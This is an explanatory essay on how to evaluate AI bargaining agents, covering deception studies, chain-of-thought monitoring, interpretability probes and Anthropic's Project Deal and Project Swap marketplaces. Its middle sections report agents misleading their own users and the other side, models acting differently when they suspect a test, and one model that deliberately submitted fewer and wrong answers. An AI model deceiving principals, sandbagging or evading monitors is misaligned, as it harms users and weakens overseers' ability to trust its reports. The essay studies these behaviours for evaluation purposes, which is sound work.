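*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) works through a simple case. One player is usually strong but sometimes weak, and can defend or retreat. The other attacks only if the first retreats, so the first does best by always defending, even when weak. If the first player knew that the second would not attack, it would be content to act honestly and retreat when weak. It therefore defends when weak in order to prevent an attack.

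Ward and colleagues also discuss real systems, including two programs trained to play the video game CoinRun. In the ordinary game the coin is always at the far right of the level, so no number of recordings would distinguish a program that pursues the coin from one that just runs to the right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of the two programs, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The other had trained with coins in many places and went for the coin wherever it was.

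The method is harder to use on language models, because changing the prompt can change more than the evaluator intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Telling a bargaining model that its partner will agree to anything could likewise make it greedier, or more concerned about fairness. It is safer to change the partner's actual behaviour over several games, so that the model can learn about the change from play.

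### Varying the setting

A bot's strategy can also depend on features of the situation other than the items or the partner. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), three leading language models played six games in which they announced their moves before making them. One model's rate of breaking its announcements ranged from 0% in one game to 98.6% in another, so its honesty could not be judged from one game alone.

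Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, varied whether the agent's user takes part, which most tests don't do. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with the same model on both sides. In half, both agents worked from written descriptions of what their users wanted. In the rest, one agent had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, whom it could consult in private and who had to approve the deal.

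Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They made more offers (5.0 against 2.9), conceded in smaller steps and usually opened more aggressively. The effect varied a lot between games. The gain was 35.8% in a game about the price of a single item, but there was no detectable gain in the game of books, hats and balls, where the agents' openings became less extreme.

With a user present, the agents also misstated their users' positions more often. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% without a user. In one case, the user called a figure a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

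This had almost no relation to how much the agent earned, though a reader who saw only the public messages might take it for a shrewd tactic. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, also looked for inaccurate claims, invented urgency and promises about things outside the deal. Agents used at least one of these on the other side in 2.6% of negotiations without a user and 5.5% of those with one, again without earning more. Some were probably mistakes, such as when one agent said that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen from $10,800 to $11,000.

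When agents negotiated for a user, they misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of negotiations, for example by reporting a better offer than the other side had made. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in half of its negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Agents without a user cannot do this, so there is no baseline.

Pan and colleagues then tried a passive user who answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in earnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of negotiations. So the extra earnings seem to depend on what the user tells the agent, while much of the bad behaviour doesn't. Longer conversations explain about a third of the increase in bad behaviour towards the other side.

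However, besides having no user to talk to, the agents without a user had the user's preferences in their prompt, while the agents with a user had to ask for them. Some of the errors may come from that difference. The users were also simulated, and Pan and colleagues don't claim to know why the behaviour changed. Still, an evaluator who had tested these agents only without users would have described a strategy that the agents didn't follow when a user was present.

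### What the agent writes to itself

Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act, but the 2017 bots did not. If the bot had written that it would ask for the books now and concede them later, there would be much stronger evidence that it was planning a feint.

Such notes can show what an agent is about to do when its announcement doesn't. *When Agents Lie* recorded each agent's private plan as well as its announcement and its move. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the agent had already planned to break.

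*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that agents' private notes changed with the rules of the game. When a game had a fixed number of rounds, for instance, Gemini noted that it would end after ten. The paper treats these notes as a record of what an agent considered relevant just before choosing, not as certain evidence of hidden mental states. That seems about right for bargaining too, because Cosentino and colleagues found that their agents' reasoning contained accurate beliefs about the other side, but that these had little effect on the offers.

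How useful a bot's written reasoning is also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for giving a certain answer. A bot might have to write out sums to find a good split, so an evaluator could see which splits it compared. But the same notes might never mention why it asked for the books, so reading the reasoning can fail even when the model needs it to do the task.

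Training can make the notes less useful. One cause, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), is rewards that don't match what the designers want. A bot whose builder wants honest bargaining but rewards only profit seems to be an example. The paper lists other possible causes, including training that pressures a model to satisfy a monitor and reasoning that never appears as text.

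That last problem is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of a plan to feint in a recent model's notes is therefore weaker evidence that it isn't feinting than it would be for an older model. A written plan to feint is still worth taking seriously, though it too needs checking.

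An evaluator can check whether a bot's notes shape its behavior by editing them. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, in which some models wrote that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from their reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added them. The text was therefore influencing what the models did. An evaluator could likewise delete a bargaining bot's sentence about conceding the books later. If the bot still asked for the books just as often, that sentence did not drive the request.

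The same article gives an example of a model whose actions did not match its notes. The model listed all ten correct answers to a question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones.

### Looking inside the network

An evaluator with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one, the evaluator records activations in cases where the answer is known and looks for a direction in them that correlates with the answer. A bargaining game suits this method well because the evaluator sets the values and can produce as many labelled cases as needed.

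More elaborate tools have a mixed record. For several years, researchers tried to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, each with a meaning a person could name. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, these features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies, and different teams found different features in the same model.

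*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both get a higher reward when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely.

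They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The Decoder reports that internal signs of this belief appeared at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, but that in most of them the model almost never wrote that it was being tested. This is a problem for every test described above, because a bargainer that recognises a test may follow a different strategy with customers.

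The descriptions need checking as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training explicitly rewards them only for allowing the second copy to rebuild the activation, not for being faithful or even readable. A plausible sentence about wanting to look generous could therefore be wrong. The researchers confirmed their main findings with independent methods, and a bargaining evaluator would have to do the same.

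The 2017 bot would be easy to study because Lewis and colleagues released their code and data, and the network's running summary of the conversation is only 128 numbers long. An evaluator could train a probe to predict, from that summary, the partner's values or the partner's likely guess about the bot's values. If the probe failed, a planned feint would become less plausible. If it succeeded, the evaluator would still have to alter the network's representation of that guess and see whether the bot stopped asking for the books.

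## Judging deals made for people whose values are not written down

In the games of hats, houses and supply contracts, researchers chose the private values, so they could check every deal against them. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of these values. Someone who sends an agent to sell an old bicycle may not know whether they would accept $40 for it, and may change their mind when they think about storing it for another winter.

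In Project Deal, a marketplace that Anthropic ran for its employees, one participant's agent announced that it wanted a bicycle and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair, for around $75. The first agent bid $55, the second suggested $65, and they agreed. The buyer paid $35 less than the announced maximum, but Anthropic gave every participant a $100 budget, so that maximum doesn't show what the bicycle was worth to this buyer. In a parallel run of the market, a weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

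### Four substitutes for a table of points

The closest substitute is to ask people for their limits before the bargaining starts. The seller gives an asking price and a minimum, the buyer gives a maximum, and the evaluator can use the minimum and maximum in place of reservation values. Suppose the bicycle's owner had named a minimum of $35 along with the asking price of $75. A sale at $65 would capture 75% of that range, and a sale at $38 would capture 7.5%. But people often guess at these figures. If the owner would have given the bicycle away to clear some space, 7.5% is far too low a score for the $38 sale.

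People find it easier to rank outcomes than to assign values to them. Most of us can say which of two books we would rather read without putting a price on either. An evaluator can use rankings to check whether a swap left both sides better off, and even whether a set of trades was Pareto-optimal, since that test only requires knowing which outcomes each person prefers. But an evaluator can't calculate joint value from rankings, because they don't show how much more someone wants their first choice than their second.

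An evaluator can also run the same market again with a different agent and compare the prices. If the owner was willing to sell at either price, the agent that got $65 did $27 better for them than the one that got $38, whatever the bicycle was worth. $65 may still have been a poor price, since a better agent might have got $80. The comparison also doesn't measure joint value, because the seller's extra $27 came from the buyer.

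The remaining option is to ask people afterwards how satisfied they are. Their answers can reflect things nobody thought to list beforehand, but they also depend on what people know about the deal.

### Satisfaction as part of a deal's worth

In *What Do People Value When They Negotiate?* (2006), Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu studied "subjective value", the social and emotional results of a negotiation as the negotiator sees them. They asked people what mattered to them in a negotiation and sorted the answers into four groups: feelings about the terms, about oneself (such as having lost face), about the process (such as whether the other side listened) and about the relationship. They built a 16-question survey from these groups. People's subjective value predicted their later negotiation decisions better than their economic results did.

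Some participants in Project Deal explicitly cared about how their agents came across. One told Claude that the other traders would be coworkers, so it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. For that person, getting an extra $5 from a colleague who felt cheated might well have been a loss. Another wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one. An evaluator who counted only dollars couldn't tell whether either participant got what they asked for.

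Satisfaction is a poor measure of how good a price is, though, because people rarely know what the other side would have accepted. The bicycle's owner could be happy with $38 until they heard about the $65. People who use an agent may know even less, since they may rely on the agent's account of the talks. Pan and colleagues' agents sometimes misled their own users, so a user could be satisfied because they believed something false.

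### A week of trading in four parallel markets

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office, and published the results in April 2026. Each volunteer gave an interview of less than ten minutes, which shaped their agent's prompt. The agents then traded on Slack, a workplace chat service, without ever checking with their owners. A program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. After the experiment, each participant received a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent.

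Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Only the trades in run A would really happen. Anthropic told participants this, and that the models differed, only after they had completed a survey about all four runs, so they had a reason to take every run seriously.

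In run A, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. People then brought in their things and exchanged them. One received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but the purchase also shows why price isn't enough to judge a deal, since a second identical snowboard wouldn't be very useful even at a bargain price.

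### Comparing the same item and the same person

A simple average of prices could easily mislead. If Opus happened to represent the owner of a snowboard and Haiku the owner of some ping-pong balls, Opus would look like the better seller.

Anthropic's simplest solution was a paired comparison of prices for the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, B and C, with Opus selling in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several bidders pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

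The other solution was a fixed-effect regression, which gives every item its own baseline price and then estimates how far each side's model moves the price from there:

price = item's baseline + run's baseline + s × (1 if the seller has Opus) + b × (1 if the buyer has Opus)

The baseline captures whatever stays the same about an item, such as its quality, so an expensive snowboard no longer counts in favour of its seller's agent. Anthropic fitted this formula to all 782 deals in the four runs and got $2.68 for s and −$2.45 for b. Everyone had Opus in runs A and D, so those runs can't compare the models, but their extra prices for the same items make the baselines more precise. The formula also accounts for the buyer's model, which the paired comparison leaves out.

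To compare the number of deals, Anthropic gave each person a baseline, instead of each item. The estimate then depends on how many more deals the same person made with Opus than with Haiku. The table shows the main results. The p-value is how often a difference at least this large would occur by chance if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
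| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 paired items | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for a market in which the median item sold for $12. The seller's gain is about 13% of the mean price, $20.05, which is probably a better comparison than the median for an average difference. The estimates are imprecise, and the range calculated from the p-values for the seller's gain could plausibly run from about $0.30 to $5.

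Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku, and for $18.63 when both had Opus. This comparison is much weaker because the two averages may cover different items. The regression implies that giving the buyer Haiku instead of Opus should raise the price by $2.45, less than half of the $5.55 gap.

The regression has a weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. It includes only completed sales, and these did not happen at random. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its $2.68 came from finding them rather than from haggling. The seller benefits either way, but an evaluator who wants to measure bargaining skill needs to separate the two.

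### One person's gain and the whole market's

Participants in run A averaged 5.4 deals each, so 2.07 more is a big advantage, but Opus agents may have won some of those deals at the expense of people with Haiku. Run A had 186 of the 782 deals, so the other three runs averaged 199, even though about half the agents in two of them used Haiku. Unless run D had many more deals than run A, the weaker agents don't seem to have reduced the total number of deals.

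The price advantages also largely cancel out when everyone has the better model. Adding the two estimates gives a price only 23 cents higher between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents. A person choosing an agent has good reason to want Opus, especially if others have it, but if the whole office upgraded, not everyone would get better prices. The office could still gain if Opus were better at getting each item to the person who wanted it most, but we can't tell from prices whether it was.

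These results all come from volunteers at one company, trading mostly cheap belongings with colleagues through models from one developer. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that agents working for companies might face very different incentives. A stronger model could have a larger advantage there, or sellers could learn to design listings that exploit weaker agents.

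### What the participants noticed

People represented by Haiku got worse prices than people represented by Opus, but the two groups gave almost the same survey answers. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported more bluntly that they had no idea they were losing out. The fairness ratings are weak evidence for either claim, because ratings on a two-sided scale can cancel out. A deal rated 2 and a deal rated 6 average 4, the same as two deals that everyone rated fair. Opus did better both as buyer and as seller, so if 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, people could have noticed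 every good and bad price and still produced these averages. The evaluator would need to report how far the ratings fell from 4, or ask each person how fair the deal was to them.

Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. A split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time if the model made no difference.

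But the test was too small to show that people had no preference. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have passed the usual 5% threshold. If 70% of all users preferred their Opus run, a test of this size would detect it only about half the time.

People who preferred the Haiku run may have made a sensible judgement about what was in the bundle. Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs by the time they ranked them, so their preference does not mean they failed to notice the prices. Someone who made 5.4 deals would gain about $14 from having Opus, and many people would give up more than that to get the one item they really wanted.

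Overall, participants liked the service, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for something like it. But they were judging the service's convenience as well as the deals, and they could say they would pay without having to do so.

### Asking for a tough negotiator

Some participants told Claude to be friendly, while others wanted it to negotiate hard and start with very low bids. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, which could easily be chance. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also easily be chance.

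Instructions may still matter. The buyers' result has a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved them $3, more than Opus saved its buyers. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. If naming a high asking price is part of bargaining aggressively, accounting for it removes some of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure.

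Other research has found that instructions matter. Warm and dominant prompts changed the results in Vaccaro and colleagues' much larger competition. In a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did, and Anthropic says its Project Deal finding is somewhat in tension with that result. Project Deal still shows that asking for a tough negotiator didn't bring a large, reliable gain in this market.

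### Trading books by ranking

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), measured people's preferences before trading began. Employees from six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. Each person's agent then went onto an open trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a standard for judging how well each agent represented its owner.

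Ten books make 45 pairs, and for each pair the evaluator can check whether the agent and its owner prefer the same book. The agent and owner agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent that swapped one book for another based on its own ranking would still go against its owner's wishes on 39% of the pairs. The mistakes would matter less if most of them involved books that the owner liked about equally.

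Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. One way to separate these causes is to compare three ways of distributing the same books and to score each one by the owners' own rankings. The scores here are invented:

| How the books end up | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible distribution by the owners' rankings | 100 |
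| Best possible distribution by the agents' guesses | 75 |
| Distribution the agents reached by trading | 70 |

In this example, the agents lose 25 points because they guessed wrong about what people liked, and 5 because they missed some trades that looked good according to those guesses. Better haggling could recover only the 5, while a longer interview might recover some of the 25. The split isn't exact, because an agent's owner might have disliked a trade that the agent missed.

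Cosentino and colleagues' car agents bargained poorly even though they knew their own side's weights, whereas the book agents traded well but had to infer their owners' tastes from a short conversation.

### Where the two markets agree

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions, which supports Project Deal's finding with a better design. Project Deal ran each arrangement of models only twice, so a lucky meeting between two agents could noticeably affect the results. Dozens of reruns average out much of that luck, and the researchers can change the instructions while keeping the people and books the same.

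The two projects differ on what holds agents back. In Project Deal, better models got better prices, which drew attention to how well agents trade. In Project Swap, trading was a smaller problem than knowing too little about the people the agents represented. Both findings can be true, since a stronger model can trade better than a weaker one even if both know too little about those people. Project Deal could hardly have found that problem, because its main results were prices and numbers of deals, and it had no ranking from each person to compare with what the agent bought.

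Better information can also benefit both owners, as when an agent learns that its owner prefers crime novels to biographies and trades biographies for crime novels with someone who prefers the reverse. Better haggling moves money from one owner to the other, so a seller's extra $2.68 costs the buyer $2.68. Someone running a market should therefore probably improve the interview before upgrading the models, although an individual user might do the opposite.

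### How to evaluate an agent without known values

An evaluator should ask people to rank possible outcomes before the agents start trading, and hide the rankings from the agents. People who rank afterwards may talk themselves into liking what they got. Asking some people twice, a week apart, also helps. If people agree with their own earlier rankings on only 85% of pairs of outcomes, an agent that matches their rankings on 61% is closer to the practical limit than it seems.

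When rerunning the market, the evaluator should first change only one person's agent, which shows what that person would gain by switching. Changing everyone's agent at once shows whether the market as a whole improves. Running the same models several times shows how much results vary by luck, as comparing runs A and D would in Project Deal. However, reruns can't make up for a narrow group of participants, because results from the same employees describe only those employees.

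A market is easy to rerun when its agents never consult their owners, but some products require agents to do so. KultureGeek's *Claude Duet* describes an Anthropic assistant that must show the user what it plans to do and wait for approval before it pays, signs a document or sends a message. A realistic rerun of a market with such agents would need either the same users or simulations of them. Since Pan and colleagues' agents bargained differently when they had a user to consult, leaving the users out could change the bargaining as well as the final decision.

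The evaluator should report price and satisfaction separately. If one agent gets $5 more per deal and another scores half a point higher on satisfaction, combining the two measures requires deciding how many dollars half a point is worth. The person who wanted to seem nice to coworkers would answer differently from the person who wanted to start with low bids. The evaluator could also measure satisfaction both before and after showing people what other agents got for the same items. If the bicycle's owner goes from delighted to annoyed on hearing about the $65, the first rating depended on not knowing the alternative.

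### What an agent owes to each side

If agents negotiate for people, someone has to decide how hard they may push. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other party, before it has its own agents do this kind of negotiating. An evaluator who accepts that standard has to report how the other side did, even if the agent represents only the seller.

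Requiring a user's approval protects against some bad deals. The man with two snowboards would presumably have refused the second if his agent had asked. But approval would do little for the owner who got $38 for the bicycle, because they could accept that price without knowing that a better agent could get $65. KultureGeek reports that Claude Duet also refuses certain actions even when the user authorises them, including trading securities and moving money between accounts. Rules like these limit the damage from a serious mistake, but they don't stop an agent from paying slightly too much on many small purchases.

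Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. An agent's skill at haggling should matter less under simple auction rules. But auctions wouldn't fix the main problem in Project Swap, because an agent that misunderstood its owner's tastes would still bid on the wrong things.

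Other writers consider how the wider market will work. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) argues that consumers' agents could go beyond searching existing offers by presenting what a person wants directly to sellers' agents. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He asks whether a person harmed by many agents' dealings could reach someone with the authority to put it right.

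That person would first have to know that something had gone wrong. Baronchelli points out that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only their outcomes. Participants in Project Deal could at least compare four versions of the same market. In an ordinary market, the bicycle's owner would have seen only the $38 price.
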